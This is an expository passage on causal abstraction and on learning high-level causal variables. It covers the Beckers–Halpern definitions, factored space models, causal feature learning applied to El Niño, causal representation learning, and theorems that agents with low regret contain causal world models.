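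Whether a transformation is exact depends on which interventions the modeller allows. In the population with twice as much LDL as HDL, total cholesterol gives an exact transformation as long as every allowed diet keeps that ratio. The doctor's drug changes the ratio, so the high-level model can't reliably predict the drug's effect.

### The stricter definitions of Beckers and Halpern

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformations are too easy to find. Any two deterministic models, however unrelated, are exact transformations of each other if each has a single context with probability 1 and the only allowed intervention is doing nothing. Only one state can then occur in each model, so it is enough for the function τ to map every state of one model to the state that occurs in the other.

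The trouble comes from choosing a convenient distribution over contexts. Beckers and Halpern therefore require a uniform transformation, in which every distribution over low-level contexts has a matching high-level distribution that makes the transformation exact. With finitely or countably many allowed interventions, this is equivalent to having a function τ_U from low-level to high-level contexts such that

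τ(M_low(u, i)) = M_high(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every allowed intervention i. The two routes now have to agree in each individual case, and not just in their overall distribution. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids the same problem in a different framework, which starts from probabilities and intervention effects instead of structural equations. It imposes agreement about interventions separately from the probabilities, so no choice of distribution can hide a mismatch.

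The definition of a uniform transformation still leaves too much freedom in choosing ω. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in one model, while the two variables are unrelated in another. Suppose also that the only interventions allowed in the first model set X₁, and the only ones allowed in the second set both variables to the same value. Corresponding interventions then always give the same results, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first.

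Beckers and Halpern remove this freedom by deriving ω from τ. The low-level intervention do(X = x) corresponds to the high-level intervention do(Y = y) only if

τ(all low-level states with X = x) = all high-level states with Y = y

Setting both LDL and HDL fixes total cholesterol but not the risk score, so it corresponds to setting the total. Setting LDL alone only puts a lower limit on the total, so it corresponds to no high-level intervention. A τ-abstraction is a uniform transformation whose ω is derived from τ in this way, and in which both τ and τ_U cover every high-level possibility. The last requirement excludes high-level models with extra variables that correspond to nothing in the low-level model.

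A τ-abstraction still depends on a list of allowed interventions. In a strong τ-abstraction, the two levels must agree about every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart, and every high-level intervention must be the counterpart of some low-level one. Total cholesterol fails this test even in the population with the fixed ratio. Two units of LDL with one of HDL give a total of 3 and a score of 3, but three units of HDL alone give a total of 3 and a score of −3.

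Some useful summaries fail it too. Suppose the low-level variables are an object's mass, speed and height, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, since the speed and height can still vary, so by the definition it corresponds to doing nothing at the high level. But changing the mass of a moving object changes its energy. Beckers and Halpern keep the high-level model by ruling out interventions that set only the mass. In another of their examples, the high-level variables count the black pixels in the upper half and the left half of a 100 × 100 picture. If the upper half is entirely black, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels, so one can't set the first count without restricting the second.

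The strictest definition, constructive abstraction, is a strong τ-abstraction in which the low-level variables split into separate clusters and each high-level variable summarises one cluster. Some low-level variables may be left out. For example, suppose 99 voters belong to three groups of 33, and members of each group react the same way to campaign advertisements. A high-level model can replace the 99 votes with three group totals. Setting all the votes in a group then corresponds to setting that group's total, but setting one person's vote has no high-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern expected this definition to be the most useful in practice, and interpretability researchers use it to test what neural networks compute.

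In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth took the main idea of τ-abstraction to be that the choice of summary determines how interventions correspond. He was less satisfied with constructive abstraction. Beckers and Halpern had conjectured that every strong τ-abstraction is constructive, apart from some technical exceptions, and Wentworth thought this was probably wrong. His example was a fluid made of particles. The density at a point summarises whichever particles happen to be there, so the particles can't be sorted into the fixed clusters that constructive abstraction requires. The clusters are easy to find if the same system is described by the mass and momentum at each point.

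A commenter on the post, evidently Wentworth, withdraws this example because the fluid model isn't a τ-abstraction of the particle model. He adds that τ-abstraction now seems to apply much less widely than he had thought. This is a serious limitation, since fluids are a standard example of a successful high-level description.

The comment offers another counterexample. In a simple version, two drawers hold copies of two quantities, and a coin flip determines which drawer holds which. The high-level model contains the two quantities but not the drawers. Finding either quantity in the low-level model requires both the drawers' contents and the result of the coin flip, so the coin would have to belong to two clusters at once. The two levels still agree about every intervention that has a counterpart. The example seems to work for this τ, but a full refutation would also have to show that no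 other τ makes the same high-level model constructive.

### How far a high-level model is from the truth

In practice, high-level models are rarely exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a model of El Niño that Chalupka and colleagues learned from wind speeds and sea temperatures across the equatorial Pacific. The model reduces the wind map to one variable and the temperature map to another. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. Many different wind maps count as the same high-level cause, and the model's predictions are only approximately right for each.

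Beckers and colleagues measure the error by comparing the same two routes as before. They choose a distance d between high-level states and define

error = min over τ_U of max over u and i of d( τ(M_low(u, i)), M_high(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

The approximation error is the largest disagreement between the two models over all contexts and allowed interventions, with low-level contexts matched to high-level ones to make that disagreement as small as possible. It is zero exactly when the high-level model is a τ-abstraction of the low-level one. If the contexts have probabilities, one can average over them instead of taking the maximum.

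Even then, the worst intervention determines the result. If LDL and HDL come in whole units, a total of 3 can produce a risk score of 6, 3, 0 or −3. The best single prediction is 1.5, which can be wrong by 4.5. But some low-level interventions are so unlikely that they hardly matter. Someone who sets a room to 70°F won't superheat one corner and freeze the rest, even though that could produce the right average energy. A heater with a fan will most likely spread the warmth fairly evenly.

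Beckers and colleagues therefore add an intervention distribution P(i | j), the probability that someone who performs the high-level intervention j does so by means of the low-level intervention i. The error becomes

error = min over τ_U of max over j of Σᵤ P(u) Σᵢ P(i | j) · d( τ(M_low(u, i)), M_high(τ_U(u), j) )

Suppose that 90% of the diets with a total of 3 produce two units of LDL and one of HDL, and the other 10% produce one unit of LDL and two of HDL. A high-level model that predicts a score of 3 now has an average error of only 0.3. This average is useful only while people keep using those diets in those proportions. For cases where large errors are especially harmful, Beckers and colleagues also propose measuring the probability that the error exceeds some threshold. In this example, a patient has a 10% chance of a score that differs from the prediction by 3.

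A small error in the low-level model can also become a large one at the high level. For a 2 kg object moving at 100 metres per second, a speed error of 1 metre per second changes the kinetic energy by about 200 joules. The error of a high-level model built on an approximate low-level one therefore depends on how much τ magnifies differences. Summarising an exact model first and then approximating the summary gives an error no larger than that of the approximation.

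### Why one graph cannot hold both levels

All these definitions use two separate causal models and a map between them. Putting the molecules and the temperature in a single DAG would be simpler but generally fails, for reasons Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) explain in *Factored space models*.

Let X be the list of all the molecules' energies and let Y be their mean. Let Z be the reading of a thermometer, equal to Y plus some independent noise. These variables have three properties:

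- X and Z are independent given Y, because the reading depends on the molecules only through their mean.
- Y and Z are independent given X, because anyone who knows X already knows Y.
- Z is not independent of X and Y together.

A graph can't represent all three properties. An arrow between Y and Z implies that they are dependent whatever else is known, which contradicts the second property. An arrow between X and Z contradicts the first in the same way. With neither arrow, the graph implies that Z is independent of both X and Y, which contradicts the third.

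The general rule for reading conditional independences from a DAG is d-separation, which checks whether the known variables block every path between two others. D-separation always satisfies the intersection axiom: if Z is independent of X given Y, and of Y given X, then Z is independent of X and Y together. Probability distributions may not satisfy this axiom when some combinations of values are impossible, such as a mean that differs from the average of its parts.

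The same difficulty arises with cholesterol. If heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, it is independent of LDL and HDL given the total. But as Spirtes and Scheines point out, a graph with causal arrows from LDL and HDL to heart disease doesn't imply this independence. So the usual faithfulness assumption, that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph, would rule out the only case in which intervening on the total has a determinate effect.

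Interventions also make little sense in such a graph. In X → Y → Z, the intervention do(Y = y) removes the dependence of the mean Y on the molecules, so the model would describe a gas whose mean energy differs from the mean of its molecules' energies.

### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a list of independent sources of randomness, called factors. The set Ω of all possible outcomes is the product of the factors' possible values, and the probability of an outcome is a product too:

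Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₙ and P(ω) = P(ω₁) · P(ω₂) ⋯ P(ωₙ)

Every variable at every level is a function on Ω, so a mean is a variable in the same sense as the numbers it averages. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

Structural independence differs from ordinary statistical independence. Suppose the factors are two coin flips, X₁ and X₂. The history of each flip contains only that flip, and the history of their XOR contains both. If the coins are fair, any two of these three variables are statistically independent, but only X₁ and X₂ are structurally independent, because the XOR's history overlaps with each of theirs.

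If the coins are biased, so that X₁ = 1 has probability p and X₂ = 1 has probability q, then

P(X₁ = 1, XOR = 1) − P(X₁ = 1) · P(XOR = 1) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)

This is zero when q is exactly one half, but not when q is 0.51, unless the first coin always lands the same way. A slight bias in the second coin therefore makes the first coin and the XOR dependent. (Garrabrant and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the first coin, but that would make the second coin and the XOR dependent.) X₁ and X₂ remain independent whatever the biases.

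Conditioning can link factors that were independent. If the two coins are known to match, knowing one tells you the other, although each still depends on only one flip. The history of a variable given an event C is therefore the smallest set of factors that determines the variable within C and that C doesn't link to the remaining factors. Given that the coins match, the history of X₁ consists of both flips. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value have no factor in common.

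The main theorem is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are statistically independent given Z in every distribution that factorises over Ω. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that checking any small region of these distributions is enough, because independence is a polynomial equation in the probabilities, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere. Checking only fair coins is not enough, because any region around them also contains biased coins.

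The theorem gives the right results for the thermometer. Let the factors be the energies of the molecules, assumed independent, and the thermometer's noise. Given the mean, the history of the reading contains only the noise and the history of the molecules contains only their energies, so the two are structurally independent. Given all the energies, the mean is a constant with an empty history, so it is structurally independent of the reading. If nothing is given, the histories overlap, so the reading depends on the molecules.

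We can turn any DAG of finitely many discrete variables into a factored space by giving each variable one factor for every combination of its parents' values. For a box's temperature and one sensor, the factors are the temperature, what the sensor would read if the box were hot, and what it would read if the box were cold. Structural independence between the original variables then agrees with d-separation, so the classical result about d-separation is a special case of the theorem.

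Histories also order variables in time. Garrabrant and colleagues count X as before Y if the history of X is contained in the history of Y. In a factored space built from a DAG, one of the original variables comes strictly before another exactly when it is an ancestor of the other. The order also applies across levels, so one molecule's energy comes before the mean energy, which comes before the thermometer reading.

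Garrabrant and colleagues don't define interventions in the main text of their paper. Their theorem describes which independences remain when the factors' distributions change, but not which molecules to speed up to raise the temperature. Specifying that still requires the mappings of Rubenstein and colleagues or of Beckers and Halpern.

The data may also fit several sets of factors. Every distribution has a trivial factored space model with a single factor, on which everything that varies depends. Even models with two factors can be ambiguous. Given two fair coins and their XOR, any two of the three variables can serve as the factors, because any two are independent and determine the third. If both coins are slightly biased, only the coins are still independent of each other, so only they can serve as the factors.

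## Learning high-level causal variables from data

The definitions of causal abstraction let us test a high-level model that someone has already proposed. A learner that starts from pixels or weather readings must first build the high-level variables by grouping or transforming the low-level ones. It must then find out which of the new variables cause which, and check the answer by intervening.

One way to build the variables is to compress the data. *Multi-granularity Causal Structure Learning* (2023) uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. The method then searches for causal structure among those numbers. But variables that are good for rebuilding data may be bad for predicting the effects of interventions, as total cholesterol was in the population with a fixed ratio of LDL to HDL.

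### Merging states that have the same effect

Causal feature learning builds high-level variables from effects instead. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) introduced it for images and a behaviour T that the images may influence, such as a person's response. In the paper's main example, an image can contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. When a hidden coin H lands heads, it puts a vertical bar in the image and separately makes the behaviour more likely. A second coin controls the horizontal bar, which influences the behaviour only through the image. Chalupka's thesis gives probabilities that correspond to the following table.

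| Bars in the image | Chance of the behaviour when someone merely observes the image | Chance of the behaviour when an experimenter chooses the image |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 5/6 |
| Horizontal only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Vertical only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Neither | 0 | 1/6 |

The columns differ because a vertical bar that occurs naturally reveals how the coin landed, while one that an experimenter draws reveals nothing about it. Writing man(i) for the act of replacing the image with image i, the two probabilities are

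P(T | i) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) · P(h | i)

P(T | man(i)) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) · P(h)

For an image with a horizontal bar, the behaviour has probability 1 after heads and 2/3 after tails. The experimenter's images occur equally often with heads and tails, so the average probability of the behaviour is 5/6.

The observational partition groups images with the same P(T | i), and here it has four classes. The causal partition groups images with the same P(T | man(i)), and it has only two classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one. The high-level cause is the variable whose value is an image's causal class.

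Passive data can't show that the four classes should become two. The first column would be the same if there were no hidden coin behind the behaviour and each kind of image had the effect shown there, and all four classes would then be causally distinct. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to choose which images people see. The method also assumes that the behaviour comes after the image and that the image doesn't already depict it.

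Passive data can still greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem, the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one, so it merges observational classes but never splits them. An experimenter can therefore use passive data to sort the images into observational classes, test one image from each class, and merge the classes whose effects agree. In this example, that takes four experiments instead of one for each of the about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels.

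"Almost always" allows for exceptions that arise by coincidence. Suppose the first column read 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The two middle kinds of image would then share an observational class, even though a horizontal bar placed by an experimenter would produce the behaviour with probability 3/4 and a vertical bar with probability 1/4. Changing either 1/2 even slightly would put the two kinds in different observational classes.

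This example also explains why Chalupka and his coauthors had to correct the first version of the theorem, which claimed that almost all distributions with a given observational partition obey it. But in most distributions where the two middle classes have equal observational probabilities, they have different effects. The version in Chalupka's thesis instead fixes the causal partition and a confounding partition, which groups images that are equally probable under every state of H. Among all distributions of T, H and the image with these two partitions, the exceptions have measure zero.

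The corrected theorem is about as trustworthy as the faithfulness assumption, which also rules out exact coincidences. With limited data, though, a learner can wrongly merge two classes that are only nearly equal, and such near-coincidences don't have measure zero.

Two learners who start from the same images and the same behaviour, and who run enough experiments, must arrive at the same causal partition, because the partition is defined only by effects. This is a form of convergence, but it depends on the choice of behaviour. A behaviour that responded to vertical bars would give a different partition. The partition also need not be small. If every image had a slightly different effect, each would be its own class, and Chalupka and his coauthors point out that exact ties between effects are a measure-zero event. High-level causes therefore exist only where different low-level states have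 approximately equal effects, which is a causal counterpart of the abstractability claim.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, dropped the requirement that somebody name the behaviour in advance. Their method takes low-level inputs i and low-level outputs j, and groups the outputs as well:

j₁ and j₂ belong together if P(j₁ | man(i)) = P(j₂ | man(i)) for every i

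One experiment used 10,000 images and a simulation of 100 neurons. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same half fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other half fired in a separate rhythm half the time, regardless of the image. The method estimated the probability of each response given each image, clustered the images by their effects and the responses by their causes, and merged clusters that behaved alike. It recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response without splitting them by the irrelevant rhythm, as ordinary clustering would have done.

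The rule for outputs seems too strict. If j₁ is half as likely as j₂ for every image, either response gives the same evidence about which image caused it. The rule still separates them, so the learned effects partly reflect how common each response is.

### Recovering El Niño from wind and temperature maps

El Niño is a recurring warming of the eastern tropical Pacific. Forecasters usually identify it by checking whether the average surface temperature in a region called Niño 3.4 is more than 0.5 °C above normal. During its opposite, La Niña, the average is more than 0.5 °C below normal. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) asked whether an algorithm could find these states without being given any information about them.

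The dataset contains 13,140 maps of west-to-east wind and 13,140 maps of sea temperature, covering the Pacific within 10 degrees of the equator from 1979 to 2014. Each map is a weekly average on a 9 × 55 grid. Some of the values come from a climate model that fills the gaps between real observations.

The algorithm trains a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map, and clusters the predictions into four wind states. For each temperature map, it then measures the distance to similar maps that occurred under each wind state. A short distance means such maps are common under that wind state. Finally, it clusters these distances into four temperature states.

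In one of the temperature states, about 75% of the maps were above the El Niño threshold, and in another about 85% were below the La Niña threshold. The El Niño state occurred only when the wind near the western equator was unusually westerly. It accounted for about a quarter of those weeks, and in the rest the water off the American coast was merely warm. (The paper is inconsistent about strong El Niños, more than 1.5 °C above normal, giving their share of the El Niño state as both over half and about a quarter.)

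Chalupka and colleagues repeated the analysis with between 2 and 16 states. Two or three were too few to isolate El Niño and La Niña, but with more states both remained. Ordinary clustering of the temperature maps never did better for the same number of states, and with only a few it did much worse. When the researchers shuffled the weeks, so that each wind map was paired with a random temperature map, all four wind states predicted the same mix of temperature states and El Niño disappeared. The match therefore seems to depend on how wind and temperature are paired, not just on the appearance or frequency of the temperature maps. However, the percentages count only false alarms, not the El Niño weeks that ended up in other states.

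The causal part of the result is much weaker, as Chalupka and colleagues accept. All the data are observational, and the sea's temperature also changes the wind. The coarsening theorem doesn't cover such feedback, so it can't justify their remark that two wind maps in the same state are guaranteed to have the same effect. The algorithm also compares only average predicted temperatures, and two wind maps with the same predicted average could still lead to different temperature distributions. The recovered partition is therefore only observational. Its agreement with the experts' concept is good evidence that the concept is natural, but not that the wind state is a cause. To test that, the researchers suggested changing the wind in a detailed climate model to see whether El Niño becomes more likely.

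In *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) extended the theorem to continuous outcomes by dividing them into intervals, and applied the method to two randomised trials. In the first, on job training, the clusters suggested that training did less for the earnings of younger participants. A regression showed a large and statistically significant difference between people above and below the average age, but it used the same dataset, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

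The second trial offered 3,347 people a free subscription to the liberal *Washington Post* or the conservative *Washington Times*, or nothing. In the original analysis, both newspapers moved readers slightly towards liberal views, though neither effect was significant. When Huang and colleagues replaced the readers' background characteristics with learned clusters, the estimated effect of the *Times* became conservative. This change of sign is weak evidence for the clusters, even though the new direction may seem more sensible, because the estimates remained about as uncertain as before. The trials randomly assigned the newspapers and the training, but nobody intervened on the ages or political histories that the clusters summarise.

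### Latent factors that passive data cannot separate

Causal feature learning finds one cause and one effect. Causal representation learning aims for several latent variables and the graph that connects them. It assumes that latent variables Z₁, …, Z_d, which influence one another, produce the observations X through an unknown function, X = g(Z). The learner sees only X. Success means recovering each latent up to its name and its units, which *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) expresses as

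learned Zⱼ = ψⱼ(true Z_π(j))

where π reorders the latents and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of one number. A weaker kind of success recovers only blocks of latents, with the members of each block mixed together.

Without further assumptions even this is out of reach. Suppose that photographs show a ball whose horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of a table, Z₁ and Z₂, are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Another learner describes the ball by its position along the two diagonals:

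D₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and D₂ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

These are also independent and follow the same distribution, so both learners explain every collection of photographs equally well. The same is true for any other pair of perpendicular directions.

The problem also arises when the latents aren't normally distributed. If g can be nonlinear, one can convert any independent continuous latents into normal ones, rotate them, and convert them back. Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, when many researchers hoped neural networks would separate such factors unaided. The gear's rotation speed and temperature presented the same problem.

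An intervention can distinguish Z₁ and Z₂ from the diagonals D₁ and D₂. Suppose someone shakes the table from side to side, which doubles the standard deviation of Z₁ and leaves Z₂ alone. D₁ and D₂ both vary more than before, and they have a correlation of 0.6. A learner who knows that the shaking affected only one latent variable can rule out the diagonals. The learner doesn't need to know which variable it was, but the inference depends on the assumption that there was only one.

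*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys several ways researchers have weakened this assumption. Some results allow a highly nonlinear g and unknown intervention targets, if each intervention affects one latent and the latents follow a linear model with Gaussian noise. Others use pairs of observations from before and after an intervention, which show directly what changed, or time sequences with known interventions. Time order also helps determine which way the causal arrows point, since a later event can't cause an earlier one.

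When different mechanisms change in different environments, each environment can serve as an intervention. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that, in its model, environments that each change several unknown latents can identify the graph, the latents, the intervention targets and the function that produces the observations, up to names and scale. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of latents. Less informative interventions leave more ambiguity, and according to *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), the available interventions typically determine how much a learner can recover.

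### A theorem with anchors

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, prove an identifiability theorem that also connects to causal abstraction. They assume that the observed variables X₁, …, Xₙ influence one another only through m latent factors. The causal graph is acyclic, and each arrow runs either from an observed variable to a factor or from a factor to an observed variable. Each factor is a deterministic function of its parents.

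Let A record which observed variables influence which others through a single factor, let Q record the arrows into the factors, and let R record the arrows out of them:

Aᵢⱼ = 1 if, for some factor k, Qᵢₖ = 1 and Rⱼₖ = 1; otherwise Aᵢⱼ = 0

An in-anchor of a factor is an observed variable that feeds this factor and no other. An out-anchor is an observed variable fed by this factor and no other. The theorem is that if every factor has at least one of each, then A determines Q and R, except for the order in which the factors are numbered.

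For example, suppose X₁ influences X₄ and X₅, X₃ influences X₅ and X₆, and X₂ influences X₄, X₅ and X₆. In-anchors are easy to spot because no other variable influences a non-empty strict subset of the variables they influence. Here, X₁ and X₃ are in-anchors. An in-anchor has the same outgoing arrows as its factor, so one factor feeds X₄ and X₅, and another feeds X₅ and X₆. X₂ must feed both factors. X₂ and X₅ each belong to two factors, which a constructive abstraction would not allow because its clusters are separate.

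The theorem leaves the values of the factors open. Any invertible recoding of a factor makes the same predictions, including predictions about interventions on the observed variables. If each factor is a weighted sum of its parents plus a constant, and all variables take real values, a second theorem shows that the only remaining freedom is

new value = α · old value + β, with α ≠ 0

which is the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit, apart from a possible change of sign.

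Both theorems assume that the influences among the observed variables are known. To learn these influences, Saulus and colleagues assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes. They cite an earlier result that, under these assumptions, passive data determine all the arrows if every factor has at least two parents. This seems too strong as stated. Suppose one factor carries X₁ and X₂ to X₃, and another carries X₁, X₂ and X₃ to X₄. Swapping X₃ and X₄ reverses the arrow between them and gives a Markov equivalent graph. The anchor condition excludes this case, and interventional data can settle the direction in others.

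A third theorem shows that the factors form a uniform transformation of the low-level model, in the sense of Beckers and Halpern. However, setting an observed variable changes the equation that computes a factor, whereas a usual high-level intervention would set the factor to a value. The high-level model has fewer variables than the low-level one, but it isn't a much smaller description because it keeps all the noise.

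The experiments used simulated systems with 16 to 128 observed variables and 3 to 8 factors, all built to have anchors, and the training data included interventions. For each type of system, Saulus and colleagues generated five graphs, trained 60 models on each, and measured the correlation between the learned factors and the true ones. Where the theory predicts recovery up to scale, the correlation averaged 0.83, and the averages for six types of system that they report in detail ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. A perfect score is 1, but deliberate mixtures of the true factors still scored between 0.64 and 0.70, so the lower results are not far above the score for factors that contain the right information but divide it incorrectly. The results also varied considerably between graphs, although all the graphs met the assumptions.

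### Learning the map between two given models

Sometimes scientists already have causal models at two levels and only want to know how the variables correspond. The learner then receives data from both models and a list that pairs low-level interventions with high-level ones. It looks for the summary function τ that comes closest to an exact transformation, where intervening on the low-level model and then applying τ gives the same result as making the paired intervention on the high-level model.

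*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) describes several such methods. Zennaro and colleagues (2023) jointly learn which low-level variables belong to which high-level ones and how their values correspond, minimising the disagreement for the worst intervention. Felekis and colleagues (2024) average over interventions and use optimal transport, which looks for the most efficient way to turn one probability distribution into another. Massidda and colleagues (2024) study the case where τ is linear, so each high-level variable is a weighted sum of low-level ones.

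Even when both the low-level and high-level models are known, the data may not determine the map τ between them. Suppose the high-level model for the population with twice as much LDL (L) as HDL (H) has a single cause, equal to the risk score. The summaries L + H, 3H and 2L − H all fit perfectly as long as diets keep the ratio fixed, but only 2L − H still gives the right score when the ratio changes.

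The 2025 method addresses this kind of failure by considering environments other than the one that supplied the data. It assumes that each variable equals a function of its parents plus independent noise, with no hidden common causes, and it learns a linear τ that solves

min over τ of max over nearby environments of the average over interventions of D( τ(P_low under do(i)), P_high under do(ω(i)) )

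Here D measures how far apart two distributions are, and "nearby" means that the noise distributions are within a chosen distance of those in the data. Setting that distance to zero recovers the earlier approach, and increasing it requires agreement under larger shifts. The method can't require exact agreement, because it pairs every low-level environment with every high-level one, and two different high-level environments can't both match the same low-level result. Felekis and colleagues report that their maps are more robust than earlier ones when the environment shifts or when the list of paired interventions contains mistakes.

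All these methods start from a high-level model, so they can't discover a concept that nobody has thought of. Methods that can discover new concepts have rarely been used outside simulations. Besides the work on El Niño and the social-science trials, *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) applied causal representation learning to real climate measurements, assuming that each measurement depends on only one latent variable. Its method grouped the measurements into geographical regions and proposed plausible links between distant ones. But nobody can intervene on a region's climate to check such a link, and there are no true latent variables to compare with the learned ones. Simulations allow both checks, but they remain small. The largest systems of Saulus and colleagues have 128 variables, about as many as the pixels in an 11-by-12 image.

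## Why agents might converge on the same causal model, and why they might not

Causal feature learning is designed to find high-level variables. Evolution and ordinary training select only for performance, so the natural abstraction hypothesis needs to explain why agents that perform well should end up with the same variables.

Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons why agents might converge. Limited bandwidth favours the smallest mediator, and robustness to lost inputs favours redundant information. Suppose one part of an agent sees five of the ten sensors on the gas box and has to help another part predict the other five. Sending all five readings takes about 3.3 bits on average, even with the best compression. Sending only the majority reading takes 1 bit, and the majority matches the temperature 99.1% of the time. If the first five sensors break, the majority of the other five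 gives the temperature just as reliably. But an agent that relied on a detail specific to the first group, such as which sensor disagreed with the rest, would lose that information.

These two pressures favour the same variable only where a natural latent exists, and their existence doesn't prove that an agent must respond to them. A selection theorem would prove this by showing that any agent that performs well enough must have a certain structure. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) proves only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A controller that always does the same thing meets that condition, so the theorem doesn't show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though many people read it that way.

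### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result. In their setup, an agent makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on some variables in the environment. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible:

δ = best possible expected utility − agent's expected utility

The environment can also shift through local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or adding 1 to it. A mixture of local interventions performs one of several at random, with known probabilities. If an agent makes the best decision under every such mixture when told which one applies, then for almost all environments its decisions determine the causal DAG and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility.

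The theorem assumes that each variable has finitely many values, and that the list of variables includes every common cause. The decision must not change anything in the environment that affects the utility, just as a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. The theorem also assumes that no single decision is best in every state of the environment. Whoever recovers the model must know the utility function. "Almost all" excludes coincidences, such as a variable that changes only the spread of another variable and so never affects the expected utility.

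The gas box with one sensor shows how the method works. The box is hot half the time, and the sensor is right nine times in ten. An agent that sees neither the box nor the sensor has to decide whether to open a vent. The agent earns nothing if it keeps the vent shut, and if it opens the vent, it earns the following:

| | Sensor reads "hot" | Sensor reads "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Box is hot | 2 | 1 |
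| Box is cold | −1 | −2 |

Let p be the probability that the box is hot when someone forces the sensor to read "hot". As in the example with the match, p is 0.5 if the temperature T causes the reading S, and 0.9 if S causes T. Opening the vent has an expected payoff of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive in both cases. The agent opens the vent either way, so we can't tell from this choice alone which arrow is right.

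To find p, we mix this intervention with another one that makes keeping the vent shut the better choice. With probability q, we only force the sensor to read "hot". With probability 1 − q, we also make the box cold, so that opening the vent costs 1. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. Its expected payoff from opening the vent is

q(3p − 1) − (1 − q) = 3pq − 1

so it opens the vent only when q is above 1/(3p). If it switches at q = 0.67, then p = 0.5 and the sensor doesn't affect the temperature. If it switches at 0.37, then p = 0.9 and the sensor does. Three similar tests complete the model.

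| Intervention | Probability to recover | If T causes S | If S causes T |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(S = hot) | Box is hot | 0.5 (switch at 0.67) | 0.9 (switch at 0.37) |
| do(S = cold) | Box is hot | 0.5 (switch at 0.80) | 0.1 (switch at 0.54) |
| do(T = hot) | Sensor reads "hot" | 0.9 (switch at 0.34) | 0.5 (switch at 0.40) |
| do(T = cold) | Sensor reads "hot" | 0.1 (switch at 0.51) | 0.5 (switch at 0.57) |

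When there are more variables, Richens and Everitt start with those that enter the utility function directly and work backwards. They fix every variable except one, so that the remaining variable's distribution depends only on its parents, and recover that distribution from switching points.

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, its switching point in the first test lies between 0.60 and 0.73 when T causes S, and between 0.33 and 0.41 when S causes T, so the test can still distinguish the two graphs. If its regret can be as high as 0.5, the ranges overlap and the test can fail. In general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low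 regret.

This is a form of convergence between agents with different goals. If we changed the payoffs for the vent, an optimal agent would switch at different points, but we would recover the same causal model from those points. However, the theorem covers only variables that influence the utility. If the payoff depended only on the temperature, and T caused S, the agent could ignore the sensor, and we couldn't learn the sensor's accuracy from the agent's choices. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent contains the model in any recognisable form, since an agent could make the same decisions by looking up the right one for every shift in a huge table.

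### Agents that pursue many goals

Most agents change their environment, but the 2024 theorem only covers decisions that don't. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended it to sequences of decisions that change the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that faces new goals in a fixed environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

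A goal of depth n is a sequence of n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to another given state. One can then recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

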